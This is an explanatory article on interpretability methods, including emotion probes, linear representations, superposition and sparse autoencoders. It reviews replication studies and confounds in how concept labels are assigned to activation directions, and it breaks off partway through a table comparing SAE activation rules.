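# Linking model activations to human concepts: emotion probes, sparse autoencoders and the lack of a standard

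## Activations, directions and concepts

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a neural network. A language model contains long lists of numbers, and some researchers try to link these to human concepts, such as anger or legal language. Two common tools are emotion probes and sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Researchers using a probe start from a named emotion and look for a matching pattern in the numbers, while those using an SAE find recurring patterns first and name them later. Both methods produce a labelled pattern, but it is an open question what evidence would show that the pattern represents the concept it is labelled with.

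### From text to activations

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (an ordered list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. An activation is the vector the model computes at one layer for one token. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) uses Google's Gemma 2 27B, which has 46 layers and 4,608 numbers in each activation. A 100-token paragraph therefore produces 4,600 activations, or about 21 million numbers.

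Most current language models are transformers. Each transformer layer contains an attention block, which moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither block replaces the vector it receives. Each one computes an update and adds it:

vector after the layer = vector before the layer + attention output + MLP output

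This running vector is the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes the residual stream at layer 20 as the token's starting vector plus everything that the attention and MLP blocks of the first 20 layers have added. This description leaves out normalisation steps, which mostly rescale the contributions. Researchers can therefore work out what each block contributed, but not yet what any contribution means.

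Individual numbers in the residual stream are a poor place to look for meaning. Inside an MLP, a nonlinear function acts on each number separately, so each position, or neuron, has its own computational role. No operation in the residual stream singles out the axes in this way. Rotating the whole space and undoing the rotation in the weights that follow would change the numbers entirely but not the model's behavior. The rotation preserves how vectors are arranged relative to one another, which is why researchers look for directions.

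### Directions, dot products and cosine similarity

A direction is a vector in activation space that may represent a concept. The dot product measures how strongly an activation points along that direction. To compute it, one multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results.

Suppose activations had two numbers instead of 4,608, and that anger corresponded to the direction (1, 0) and fear to (0.6, 0.8), both of length 1. A token has the activation (2.6, 0.8). Its dot product with anger is 2.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 2.6, and with fear it is 2.6 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 2.2. Because the directions have length 1, each dot product is a projection, the distance the activation extends along that direction.

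Cosine similarity divides the dot product by the lengths of both vectors, so it depends only on the angle between them. It runs from 1 (same direction) through 0 (right angles) to −1 (opposite directions). The activation above has a length of about 2.72, so its cosine is 0.96 with anger and 0.81 with fear. The cosine between anger and fear is 0.6. Doubling the activation would double both projections but leave the cosines unchanged.

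Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that the angle between two directions depends on the choice of geometry. In the example, stretching the second coordinate tenfold lowers the cosine between anger and fear from 0.6 to about 0.07, although a suitably adjusted readout still recovers exactly the same information. Saying that two emotions have similar directions therefore describes the model in a particular coordinate system, usually the one in which its weights happen to be stored.

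### The linear representation hypothesis

The idea that models represent concepts as directions goes by the name of the linear representation hypothesis. In its strong form, every activation is approximately a sum:

activation ≈ strength₁ × direction₁ + strength₂ × direction₂ + …

with one term for each concept present. The weak form holds only that some concepts work like this. Evidence for the weak form is plentiful. As Barez and colleagues recount, simple linear functions can read a wide range of concepts from activations, and adding a direction to the activations while a model runs (steering) can change its output in the expected way.

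The strong form of the hypothesis has clear counterexamples. Yao and colleagues cite work on days of the week and months, which some models arrange in a circle. A circle needs two dimensions, so a single direction cannot represent it. Zhang and McCoy (2026) raise a different problem, word order, in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*. If a model stored the sequence 2, 1, 7 as a plain sum of a vector for 2, a vector for 1 and a vector for 7, the sum would be the same for 2, 7, 1. Each combination of number and position could have its own direction, but ordinary language would require far too many combinations. Barez and colleagues call the hypothesis a useful approximation that holds in some settings, which seems about right.

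Even where the hypothesis holds, it combines two claims, which Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) separate in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*. Linear representation means that the activation is a sum of concept directions. Linear accessibility means that a dot product can recover how much of each concept went in. In the two-number example, the activation (2.6, 0.8) is exactly 2 × anger + 1 × fear, but the projections are 2.6 and 2.2 because the two directions overlap and each projection includes some of the other concept. Recovering the true amounts requires different vectors. The dot product with (1, −0.75) gives 2 for anger, and the dot product with (0, 1.25) gives 1 for fear.

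The vector that writes anger into an activation is not necessarily the best vector for reading anger out of it. Garg and colleagues show that a clean reading of one concept depends on using a vector nearly at right angles to the directions that write all the others. Those writing directions may overlap considerably with each other. Yao and colleagues arrive at the same distinction between reading and writing vectors in a different way, and note that the two are easily confused because a computer stores both as lists of the same length.

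In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) computed one vector per emotion in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They used the same vectors to read activations and to steer the model. This is legitimate, but success at one use does not show that the vectors work for the other.

### Superposition

A model with 4,608 numbers per activation can have at most 4,608 directions that are all at right angles to one another. It surely needs more concepts than that to continue arbitrary human text. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that models represent the additional concepts by using directions that are only almost at right angles. The possible number of such directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

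They demonstrated the effect in a very small network that had to compress five input properties, of unequal importance, into two dimensions and then recover them. When all five were usually present, the network kept the two most important, at right angles to each other, and dropped the rest. When each property was absent 80% of the time, the network kept four, arranged as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

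Directions that are not perpendicular interfere with each other. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a property present at strength 1 also registers at about 0.31 on each of its neighbours. The network can still work as long as few properties are present together, because the errors then rarely add up, and a nonlinear step can filter out small amounts of noise.

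Garg and colleagues give bounds on how many dimensions a model needs to store m concepts when at most k are present in any one text. If the overlap between any two directions stays below ε/k, the total error from k active concepts stays below ε, and about k² log m dimensions are enough for this with linear readout. Because this number grows only with the logarithm of m, a model can store a very large number of concepts, but it also grows with the square of k, so doubling the number of concepts present at once requires roughly four times the dimensions. Their lower bound shows that no arrangement can use far fewer dimensions unless the readout is nonlinear.

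Superposition would explain why some neurons respond to several unrelated concepts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, illustrates this with a neuron that fires for city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. Such a neuron is called polysemantic. If there are more concept directions than neurons, most directions must involve many neurons, and each neuron will take part in many unrelated concepts. Labelling neurons one by one then fails, so researchers look for directions instead.

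In large language models, though, superposition remains a hypothesis, and neither polysemantic neurons nor interpretable SAE features prove it. Barez and colleagues cite work in which polysemantic neurons arose even though there were enough neurons to represent each concept separately. They add that the methods for separating concepts can return interpretable results where no superposition exists.

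### Three things called an activation cluster

Researchers use the phrase "activation cluster", or something close to it, for three different objects, and a label means something different on each.

"Concept" can mean a group of inputs with similar activations. In *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts*, Yu, Garg and colleagues (2026) collect the activations of many tokens in context, group those that lie near each other, and treat each group as a "latent concept", with the group's average as its vector. Hierarchical clustering, which compares every pair of tokens, tends to give coherent groups but took 229 gigabytes of memory for 200,000 tokens. K-means, which assigns each token to the nearest of a fixed number of centres, handled 500,000 tokens in under 18 gigabytes but may give less coherent groups. Researchers name the groups after forming them. In *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language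 Models* (2025), annotators labelled 500 such clusters, and in a user study, language models often produced more consistent labels than the humans did.

It can also mean a single direction that many inputs share. An angry email and an angry speech in a play differ in topic, register and period, so their activations may be far apart overall and still project strongly onto the same direction. Grouping by overall similarity would not put them together. An activation can also project onto many directions at once, unlike a token in k-means, which belongs to exactly one cluster. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of the Matterhorn, where the same activation can project strongly onto directions for tallness, symmetry, pyramid and peak.

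Finally, it can mean a group of directions that lie close to one another. Sofroniew and colleagues sorted their 171 emotion vectors into ten groups, one of which holds sadness, grief and melancholy. Each vector in that group summarises many texts, and the group's name describes a family of emotions. The grouping doesn't show whether the texts themselves form a clump, and how close the vectors are depends on the geometry chosen to measure it.

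### Two routes from pattern to concept

In the supervised approach, a researcher picks a concept first, gathers texts that show it and texts that do not, and computes a direction that tells them apart. For instance, researchers compute an emotion vector by averaging activations over stories about one emotion and subtracting the average over all emotions. The unsupervised approach starts without a chosen concept. An SAE learns to rebuild activations from a few active units out of a large set. Each learned unit is called a feature, and somebody has to name it afterwards. (Papers also use "feature" for the concept itself, which can be confusing.) *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) describes concepts as inputs to the supervised approach and outputs of the unsupervised one.

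Supervised methods usually work better than SAEs for detecting a concept known in advance. Peng and colleagues review a comparison on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player, in which classifiers trained on SAE features did no better than classifiers trained on the raw activations. In a separate comparison on 500 concepts, four simpler methods detected the concepts better than the SAE did. Peng and colleagues attribute these results to the SAE's imperfect reconstruction, which carries strictly less information than the original activation. An SAE can lack a feature for the concept in question.

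Supervised methods have a different limitation. They can find only the concepts researchers think to look for, because they need labelled examples of each one. No one can write those examples in advance for an open question such as which concepts predict engagement with a headline. Supervised methods also tend to produce a direction from any two sets of text, even poorly chosen ones, and that direction may track topic or style as well as the intended concept. It may also capture only part of how the model represents the concept. Barez and colleagues give the example of refusal. Researchers have found a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing requests, but the model may also represent refusal in other places and forms.

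The weak point of the unsupervised approach is how it names what it finds. The labelling prompt in *Beyond Linear Concepts* (2026) lists tokens that cluster together in a model's activation space and requests a two-to-six-word label for what they have in common. That wording assumes that they have something in common and that a short English phrase can express it. Barez and colleagues define "concept" broadly enough to include units of information for which humans have no word. An SAE might isolate such a unit, which a supervised search would never look for, but the labelling step might then attach the nearest familiar word.

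### What a label claims

A direction labelled "anger" should respond strongly to angry text and weakly to text that merely shares its vocabulary or subject matter. If the label is also meant to explain behaviour, changing the direction's strength should change what the model does in ways that fit anger specifically, not just any unpleasant emotion. Barez and colleagues include both conditions in their definition of a feature, which must predict a concept and be causally relevant to it. Meeting both conditions still does not establish that the label is correct, because there is no independent record of what the model represents.

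Emotions make a good test case because there are many of them and they blend into each other, so a label can be nearly right. People also divide them up in competing ways. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts discrete categories such as anger, joy and fear with a continuous map of valence (how pleasant an emotion is) and arousal (how intense it is). The labels also matter in practice, since Sofroniew and colleagues applied their vectors to alignment evaluations that Anthropic uses for its production models. They stress that representing an emotion concept does not imply that the model feels anything.

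## How an emotion probe is built

An emotion probe can be no better than the labelled texts used to build it. Sofroniew and colleagues published the most detailed method in April 2026, for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Later papers treat it as the reference point but seldom repeat it. Hollowell compared eight of them and found that only one followed its extraction steps.

### The stories

Building the probes starts with 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless", and 100 topics, such as a tenant receiving an eviction notice or two coworkers stuck in a lift. For each combination, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 12 paragraph-long stories about a character who feels the emotion, for a total of 205,200. The prompt banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms, so the stories had to convey the emotion through behaviour, bodily sensations, dialogue, thoughts and setting. In one story for "desperate", a man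 outside an office building has lost his job, his wife has left him, and he faces arrest if he tries to make contact again.

The stories for each emotion cover the same 100 topics, so a vector for "desperate" should not simply pick out text about evictions. They never contain the emotion's label, so the vector should not simply pick out that word either. Plot and vocabulary can still differ between emotions, because a desperate character and a calm one respond differently to the same eviction notice.

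Each story's label is the emotion Claude was told to write about, so someone has to check that the story depicts it. Sofroniew and colleagues read ten stories for each of thirty emotions but don't report how many matched their labels. Hollowell generated 205,200 new stories with the same prompt and model, coded 300 of them by hand, and found that 298 clearly depicted the intended emotion. In one of the two failures, a character who should have been perplexed came across as guilty. The labels seem accurate, at least in one reader's judgement, but they describe emotion as Claude writes it in short fiction, which may differ from emotion in ordinary text.

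### From stories to vectors

The next step is to run the stories back through the model and record the activations. Let h(t) be the activation at token t in one layer, and T the number of tokens in a story. The calculation then goes as follows:

story average: a(s) = average of h(t) over tokens t = 50, …, T

emotion average: μ(e) = average of a(s) over the 1,200 stories about emotion e

difference: d(e) = μ(e) − m, where m is the average of μ(e) over all 171 emotions

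cleaning: v(e) = d(e) − Σₖ (d(e) · pₖ) pₖ

The average skips the first 49 tokens because the emotion may not be apparent yet. The pₖ in the last line are principal components, the directions along which a set of activations varies most. Each has length 1 and is at right angles to the others. Sofroniew and colleagues computed them on dialogues between a person and an AI assistant, written by a model that was told to leave out all emotion, even pleasantries such as "Great question!" They kept just enough of the top components to explain 50% of the variance, and removed each emotion vector's projection onto them. The reasoning is that whatever varies among emotionless dialogues, such as format or subject matter, has nothing to do with emotion. Most of their results use vectors from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.

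To illustrate the last two steps, suppose that each activation has three numbers, the list has three emotions whose average is (2, 2, 2), and the neutral dialogues vary only along the direction (0, 1, 0).

| Emotion | Mean activation | After subtracting the average | After removing (0, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| happy | (4, 1, 2) | (2, −1, 0) | (2, 0, 0) |
| sad | (0, 1, 2) | (−2, −1, 0) | (−2, 0, 0) |
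| calm | (2, 4, 2) | (0, 2, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

Subtracting the average removes the third coordinate, which all three emotions share and which might encode something like "this is a story". The cosine between happy and sad is now (−4 + 1) / 5 = −0.6. Removing the neutral component then makes happy and sad exact opposites, with a cosine of −1, and deletes calm altogether. This cleaning step removes everything along the neutral direction, whether it is a confound or a concept.

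The projection could remove part of the vector for calm, because dialogues without any emotion may still differ in how relaxed they sound. It is unlikely to delete an emotion completely in a space with thousands of dimensions, but partial losses do occur. In Gemma 2 27B, Hollowell found that the projection removed 18% of the variance of the raw vectors. Sofroniew and colleagues report that the step mainly smoothed out fluctuations from token to token, and that their qualitative findings also held without it. This is reassuring about the overall findings, but less so about any one of the 171 emotions.

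Subtracting the average makes the measured relation between two emotions depend on which other emotions are on the list. If the list contained only happy and sad, their average would be (2, 1, 2) and their vectors would be (2, 0, 0) and (−2, 0, 0), which are exact opposites before any cleaning.

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, discusses a real example of this. Tagliabue and colleagues computed a "pain direction" for 25 open models by subtracting the average activation over a set of control sentences, some of which were about fear and other negative emotions. This direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with fear, which seemed to show that the models represent pain and fear separately. When they later subtracted a neutral baseline instead, the cosine rose to 0.58, so much of the apparent separation had come from the original control sentences.

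### Checking the vectors on new text

None of these steps tests whether a vector responds to its emotion outside the stories, so Sofroniew and colleagues projected activations from large collections of documents and chats onto the vectors and read the passages with the strongest projections. These passages illustrated the matching emotion. They also multiplied the vectors by the matrix that turns the model's final activations into scores for the next token. The "sad" vector raised the scores of "grief", "tears" and "lonely", and the "desperate" vector raised those of "urgent" and "bankrupt".

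Top passages show what a vector responds to most strongly, but not how often it misses its emotion or responds weakly to something else. Hollowell ran vectors from Gemma 2 27B over 47,274 documents and found that in at least 52% of them, the projection peaked on a token with no conceptual content. Even when a document contained the vector's emotion word, the peak fell on that word only 6.1% of the time. The vectors could still be right, since earlier research found that models gather the sentiment of a passage on punctuation and names. The projections do seem to pick out the right stretch of text, but labelling a vector from its single strongest token would often produce nonsense.

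A second check used prompts that imply an emotion without naming it, such as a message from someone who has been out of work for 18 months and just received an eviction notice. Sofroniew and colleagues measured the activation at the colon after "Assistant", the last token before the reply. Across 12 such prompts, each written to evoke one emotion, the matching vectors generally stood out. But the "loving" vector was active on all 12, including the one about a burglar breaking in. They attributed this to the assistant's tendency to answer with empathy. If so, a projection at this position reflects the coming reply as well as the user's message.

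The most informative check changes only a number in the prompt. In one template, the user reports taking a dose of Tylenol for back pain, ranging from safe to dangerous. Sofroniew and colleagues found that as the dose rose, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active. Emotional vocabulary cannot explain the change, since the rest of the wording stays the same. In a related prompt, the user feels great after taking either 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams. Early layers showed no systematic difference between the two versions, but the "terrified" vector clearly separated them in late layers. The model needs several layers to combine the number with the drug, and the difference can appear only after that. The test does not show whether the vector represents fear or danger, since an overdose involves both.

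Negation showed a similar pattern. At the emotion word, "feeling" and "not feeling" an emotion produced similar projections in early layers, but by the late layers the projection for the negated version had dropped to almost zero.

### Local emotions and separate speakers

If a user is frightened and the assistant answers calmly, an emotion vector could track the emotion of either one. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote eight prompts in which the user's and assistant's emotions should differ, then compared projections at the end of the user's message with those at the colon before the reply. The two sets were barely correlated (r = 0.11). Projections at the colon predicted the emotional content of the reply better (r = 0.87) than those at the end of the user's message (r = 0.59).

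They conclude that the vectors are local: they represent the emotion most relevant to the current or upcoming phrase. For example, if a text mentions a calm friend and an anxious one, then later refers to the calm friend as "her", the "calm" vector becomes active again at that word in late layers. The vectors do not continuously track how any one character feels, including the assistant, though the model could still retrieve that information through attention when needed.

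In *From Encoding to Generation*, Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026) report a result consistent with this in a much smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B. They computed emotion vectors from short descriptions of situations and measured how closely user messages and the model's replies aligned with them. The mean cosine similarity with the user's emotion fell from 0.239 in the messages to 0.125 in the replies. The drop was largest for "furious" and "angry", while replies to grateful users aligned with gratitude slightly more than the users' messages did. An assistant that soothes angry people and returns thanks would produce this pattern, but the figures are based on only 20 conversations per emotion.

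The vectors for the present speaker's emotions are separate from those for the other speaker's. Sofroniew and colleagues generated dialogues in which a human and an assistant each had a randomly assigned emotion. On each speaker's turns, they computed one vector for the human's emotion and another for the assistant's. The vector for an angry human during the human's turns closely resembled the one for an angry assistant during the assistant's turns, but the vectors for the present speaker's anger and the other speaker's anger were nearly at right angles. Replacing "Human" and "Assistant" with generic names made little difference, so the distinction is between the present speaker and the other speaker, regardless of their roles.

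Two directions can therefore both reasonably be labelled "angry" but have almost nothing in common, and they may even represent different kinds of things. The present-speaker vectors closest to "the other speaker is angry" were "sorry", "guilty" and "docile", and the one closest to "the other speaker is afraid" was "valiant". The other-speaker vectors seem to include a likely reaction to the emotion, and steering results support this interpretation. Some of this pattern could come from the dialogues, because the model that wrote them may have followed its instructions better when the two assigned emotions naturally went together.

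Another experiment produced a third direction for anger. Each dialogue began by describing what a character really felt, then showed the character displaying a different emotion. In a typical example, a character is desperate after missing a promotion but stays composed in front of a colleague. Sofroniew and colleagues covered all 210 pairings of 15 emotions, with 100 examples each, and averaged the activations by the real emotion. The "anger" vector was therefore labeled by the hidden emotion, but on natural text it responded to people saying they were not angry in situations where they might well be. This became clear only when the vector was tested on text outside the dataset. Sofroniew and colleagues call these emotion deflection vectors. They had very low cosines with the story vectors for the same emotions, and the versions for positive emotions were hard to interpret.

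### A classifier that passed its test and failed

Averaging is the simplest way to get a direction from labelled activations. The alternative is to train a classifier. Logistic regression, the usual choice, gives each emotion e a weight vector w(e) and an offset b(e), and computes

score(e) = w(e) · h + b(e)

probability of e = exp(score(e)) / sum of exp(score) over all emotions

Training adjusts the weights until the correct emotions receive high probabilities. Researchers then measure accuracy on examples that they held out of training.

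Sofroniew and colleagues trained such a classifier to look for what the story vectors lacked, a lasting record of a character's emotion. The training data were dialogues and stories in which an opening passage stated how a character felt, and the classifier had to recover that emotion from activations on the character's own words. There were 15 emotions, so guessing would be right 6.7% of the time. On the 10% of examples held out, accuracy was:

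| What the character does | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Expresses the emotion naturally | 0.713 |
| Hides it behind another emotion | 0.760 |
| Talks about a neutral topic | 0.386 |
| Writes a story about characters with another emotion | 0.760 |
| Discusses someone else's emotion | 0.826 |

Sofroniew and colleagues also ran the classifier over natural documents, as they had done with the story vectors. The highest-scoring passages had little discernible emotional content, and the scores were very low overall. The researchers suspect that the classifier had fitted quirks of its training data, so the earlier figures may not show that the model keeps track of unexpressed emotions.

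The accuracies contain some hints of this. A probe that detects a character's emotion should do best when the character expresses it, yet this one did better when the character discussed somebody else. It scored lowest, at 0.386, on the neutral conversations, where a model wrote only the opening passage and attached it to an existing dialogue. In the other four conditions, a model wrote the character's words knowing the assigned emotion, so traces of it could slip into the phrasing. Even the 0.386 need not reflect a lasting emotional state, because the opening passage names the emotion and attention could carry the word forward.

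A trained classifier is especially good at finding such traces. Suppose that angry and calm texts differ in two coordinates. The first tracks anger, with a gap of 1 between the group averages and a standard deviation of 1 within each group. The second tracks some habit of the model that wrote the texts, with a gap of only 0.1 but a standard deviation of 0.01. The difference of means is (1, 0.1), which points almost entirely along anger. If the coordinates vary independently and follow normal distributions, the best linear classifier weights each one by its gap divided by its variance, so anger gets a weight of 1 and the habit gets 1,000. Its held-out accuracy will be almost perfect, compared with about 69% for a classifier that uses only the anger coordinate. In text by other writers, the habit is unrelated to anger, so the classifier will pick out passages that have nothing to do with anger.

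Held-out accuracy measures how well a probe works on new examples from the same source. If a shortcut is present throughout the dataset, the held-out part contains it too, and collecting more data of the same kind will not help. Averaging is less likely to rely on a shortcut because it isn't optimized to separate the groups, but it still picks up any large difference between them.

### Control tasks and word-vector baselines

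Doubts about probe accuracy are older than emotion vectors. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks for probes that read grammatical properties, such as parts of speech, from activations. To build one, a researcher gives every word in the vocabulary a random label and trains the same kind of probe on the same activations to predict it. The labels mean nothing, so the probe can succeed only by memorising which word received which label. Hewitt and Liang called the gap between the two results selectivity:

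selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A probe that scores 95% on parts of speech and 90% on random labels has a selectivity of 5 points. It can evidently learn almost any assignment of labels to words, so its 95% is weak evidence of how the model represents grammar. Hewitt and Liang found that popular probes of the time were not very selective. A similar check for an emotion probe might assign a random emotion to each of the 100 story topics and test the probe on new stories about the same topics.

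Such a control task might not have exposed the failed classifier. Control tasks detect memorisation, but a probe can also rely on a quirk of phrasing that regularly accompanies angry dialogues in a dataset. That probe would do well on the real labels and badly on the random ones, so it would appear highly selective.

Barenholtz tested for a different shortcut, vocabulary. Static word vectors give each word one fixed list of numbers, computed from the words it tends to appear with. Averaging them over a story ignores word order and involves no language model. Barenholtz had a small open model write 709 stories about 12 emotions, under the same ban on naming the emotion, and applied the emotion vector recipe to the stories' averages. On topics held out from the calculation, this method identified the right emotion for 41% to 51% of the stories, depending on the set of word vectors, compared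 with 8.3% for guessing. Directions computed from the 12 emotion words alone reached 28% to 33%.

Banning the emotion's name from the stories therefore does not rule out an explanation based on words. The story about the man outside the office building never uses "desperate", but it is full of words that often appear near it. Sofroniew and colleagues partly expected this, noting that a simple embedding model might recover much of the same structure from their stories. The baseline cannot show how much Claude's activations add, because the original stories are unreleased and Barenholtz had to use others. It also cannot account for the results on the Tylenol prompts, where the words hardly change. Those prompts are therefore better evidence than the top passages, even though there are far fewer of them.

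### Emotion probes in open models

Researchers outside Anthropic cannot inspect Claude's activations, so they study models with public weights. Some train classifiers, and others repeat the averaging method.

*Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (Zhang and Zhong, 2025), the first and largest classifier study, used about 400,000 Reddit-style utterances in seven classes (anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness, surprise and neutral). Some were real comments, some were neutral comments that a model had rewritten to add emotion, and some were synthetic. Zhang and Zhong trained small two-layer networks on activations from seven Qwen3 and LLaMA models. Final-layer accuracy rose from 72% for the smallest Qwen3 model to 81% for the 8-billion-parameter one, compared with about 14% for guessing. In the two models they examined layer by layer, accuracy peaked halfway or three-quarters of the way through.

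These figures measure agreement with another model, Qwen3-32B, which assigned the labels. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model matched those labels 79% of the time when asked to name the emotion with the prompt used to produce them. Zhang and Zhong also report chance accuracy before the first layer, but this is weak evidence about the role of vocabulary. Their probe reads only the last token, which contains no information about the rest of the text until attention is applied.

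They also trained a probe to recover the user's original emotion from the model's reply, and it still worked after hundreds of tokens. This may still be consistent with the finding that emotion vectors are local, because a reply to an angry user reads differently throughout from a reply to a happy one. A trained probe could use that difference even if the model kept no lasting record of the user's emotion.

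Bollepally and colleagues compare their probes with a classifier that sees only weighted word counts, which Zhang and Zhong do not do. They used 4,000 human-written descriptions of situations, covering ten emotions, and trained logistic regression probes at every layer of Llama-3.2-3B. On held-out descriptions, the best probe reached 63.6% accuracy, compared with 54.6% for the word-count classifier and 10% for guessing. Most of the probe's success can therefore be matched without a language model, and the 9-point gap between the probe and the word-count classifier is a fairer estimate of what the activations contribute.

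Two studies repeat the averaging recipe and compare the resulting vectors with human ratings of valence and arousal. Hollowell kept every disclosed setting and changed only the model, to the base version of Gemma 2 27B, which was not trained as an assistant. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) used Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B on a smaller scale, with 9 stories per emotion and 40 neutral texts. Each model wrote its own set of stories, so they could test both models on both sets. The table gives the correlation of the vectors' first two main axes with the ratings.

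| Study | Model | Writer of the stories | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sofroniew and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Hollowell | Gemma 2 27B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| van der Ben and colleagues | Apertus-8B | Apertus-8B | 0.72 | 0.17 |
| van der Ben and colleagues | Apertus-8B | Gemma-4-E4B | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| van der Ben and colleagues | Gemma-4-E4B | Apertus-8B | 0.79 | 0.21 |
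| van der Ben and colleagues | Gemma-4-E4B | Gemma-4-E4B | 0.83 | 0.41 |

Valence replicates in every row, and *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* reports an arrangement by valence and arousal in three more open models, using distances between representations. But the rows of the table are not strictly comparable. Sofroniew and colleagues and Hollowell both fixed the layer at two-thirds depth, while van der Ben and colleagues report the best layer for each figure and use a different set of human ratings. In their models, the result depends heavily on the layer. In Apertus-8B the valence correlation stayed near zero through the first half of the layers and then rose sharply. In Gemma-4-E4B it peaked early, and on the Apertus stories it fell to almost nothing by layer 18 of 42 and recovered only slightly. Someone who tested Gemma on those stories at two-thirds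 depth would have concluded that the finding did not replicate.

The evidence for arousal is weaker. Its correlation in van der Ben and colleagues' study depended mostly on which model had written the stories. Both models did better on Gemma's stories, so the cause is probably the texts rather than a match between a model and its own writing. Hollowell's 0.67 appeared only with all 171 emotions and only in late layers. Hollowell does not count arousal as replicated, because the study required an axis to hold up across different sets of emotions and different depths.

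Hollowell also measured the same correlations on the model's token embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer. The correlation was already 0.48 for valence and 0.18 for arousal. Much of the valence result is therefore present in the embeddings, so finding it in another model is weak evidence about what the layers compute. The arousal result depends more on the layers and has also been harder to reproduce.

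## How a sparse autoencoder finds features

A sparse autoencoder learns without labels from the activations of one layer of a language model as the model processes ordinary text, often hundreds of millions of tokens. Nothing in this training refers to emotion, so the features depend on the activations and on how the training objective scores ways of reconstructing them.

### Encoder, decoder and loss

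Let x be an activation. In the original design, an SAE performs two steps:

encoder: f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

decoder: x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The encoder takes the dot product of x with one reading vector per feature, adds an offset, and replaces negative results with zero (the ReLU function). This gives f, a list with one strength per feature. The decoder multiplies each feature's strength by that feature's writing direction, then adds up the results and a constant vector to get the reconstruction x̂. A feature's reading vector and writing direction can differ.

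The list f is usually much longer than x. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, used SAEs with up to 98,304 features on GPT-2 Small, whose activations have only 768 numbers. With so many directions available, there are countless ways to rebuild any activation. Training therefore minimises a loss with two terms:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ (f₁ + f₂ + … + f_m)

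The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is the sparsity penalty, and λ sets its weight. The goal is to have few active features, but the number of active features changes in jumps and gives the training algorithm no slope to follow, so the penalty uses their total strength instead. The decoder directions must have length 1, since otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty by halving every strength and doubling the length of every direction. In Leask and colleagues' largest SAE, about 44 of the 98,304 features were active on an average token.

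### How sparsity chooses the level of detail

Suppose the activation is (3, 4) and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). There are two simple ways to rebuild it exactly:

3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1) = (3, 4), with two active features and a total strength of 7

5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), with one active feature and a total strength of 5

Both reconstructions have zero error, but the single feature has a lower penalty. If (1, 0) stands for surprise and (0, 1) for joy, then (0.6, 0.8) stands for joyful surprise. The training objective therefore favours the more specific concept.

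The choice also affects activations that don't fit the combined direction exactly. To rebuild (4, 3), the SAE could use surprise at 4 and joy at 3, for a total of 7, or joyful surprise at 3.75 and surprise at 1.75, for a total of 5.5. The second option has the lower sparsity penalty, but it leaves the joy feature off even though the activation contains plenty of joy. Anyone relying on that feature to detect joy would miss this case.

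Leask and colleagues give a similar example with three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can have six features, one for each colour and one for each shape, and use two of them to represent a blue square. A larger dictionary can have nine features, one for each combination, and use only the "blue square" feature. The larger dictionary is sparser but has no feature for "blue". *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) describes the extreme case, in which an infinitely wide SAE could reconstruct every activation perfectly with a single active feature, without explaining anything.

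The language model might use joy and surprise separately, or treat joyful surprise as a unit. The loss cannot distinguish these cases, because it measures only how accurately and how sparsely the SAE rebuilds the activation. *From Approximation to Emergence* states a stricter limit. If two concepts always occur together in the data, no method based on reconstruction alone can reliably separate them without further assumptions.

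### TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU

The penalty on total strength is meant to limit how many features are active, but it also makes the active ones too weak. In the example, if only joyful surprise is active at strength s, the loss is (5 − s)² + λs, which is smallest at s = 5 − λ/2. With λ = 1, the strength is 4.5 instead of 5, and the SAE rebuilds (3, 4) as (2.7, 3.6). Later variants avoid this by controlling the number of active features more directly.

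A TopK SAE keeps the k largest strengths for each token and sets the rest to zero. It needs no penalty, but it allows a comma as many features as a more meaningful word. BatchTopK instead keeps the largest strengths across a whole batch of tokens, so k is only the average number of features per token. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the ranking so that a token's features don't depend on the other tokens in the batch. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature and sets any strength below it to zero. Its penalty counts active features, which requires an approximate gradient, and researchers have to adjust λ by trial and error to reach a particular level of sparsity.

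The table shows how the rules change the feature strengths of two tokens, using a dictionary of three features. Before any rule applies, the strengths are (5, 2, 0.4) for token A and (0.9, 0.3, −1) for token B.

| Rule | Token A | Token B |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 5, 2, 0.4 | 0.9, 0.3, 0 |
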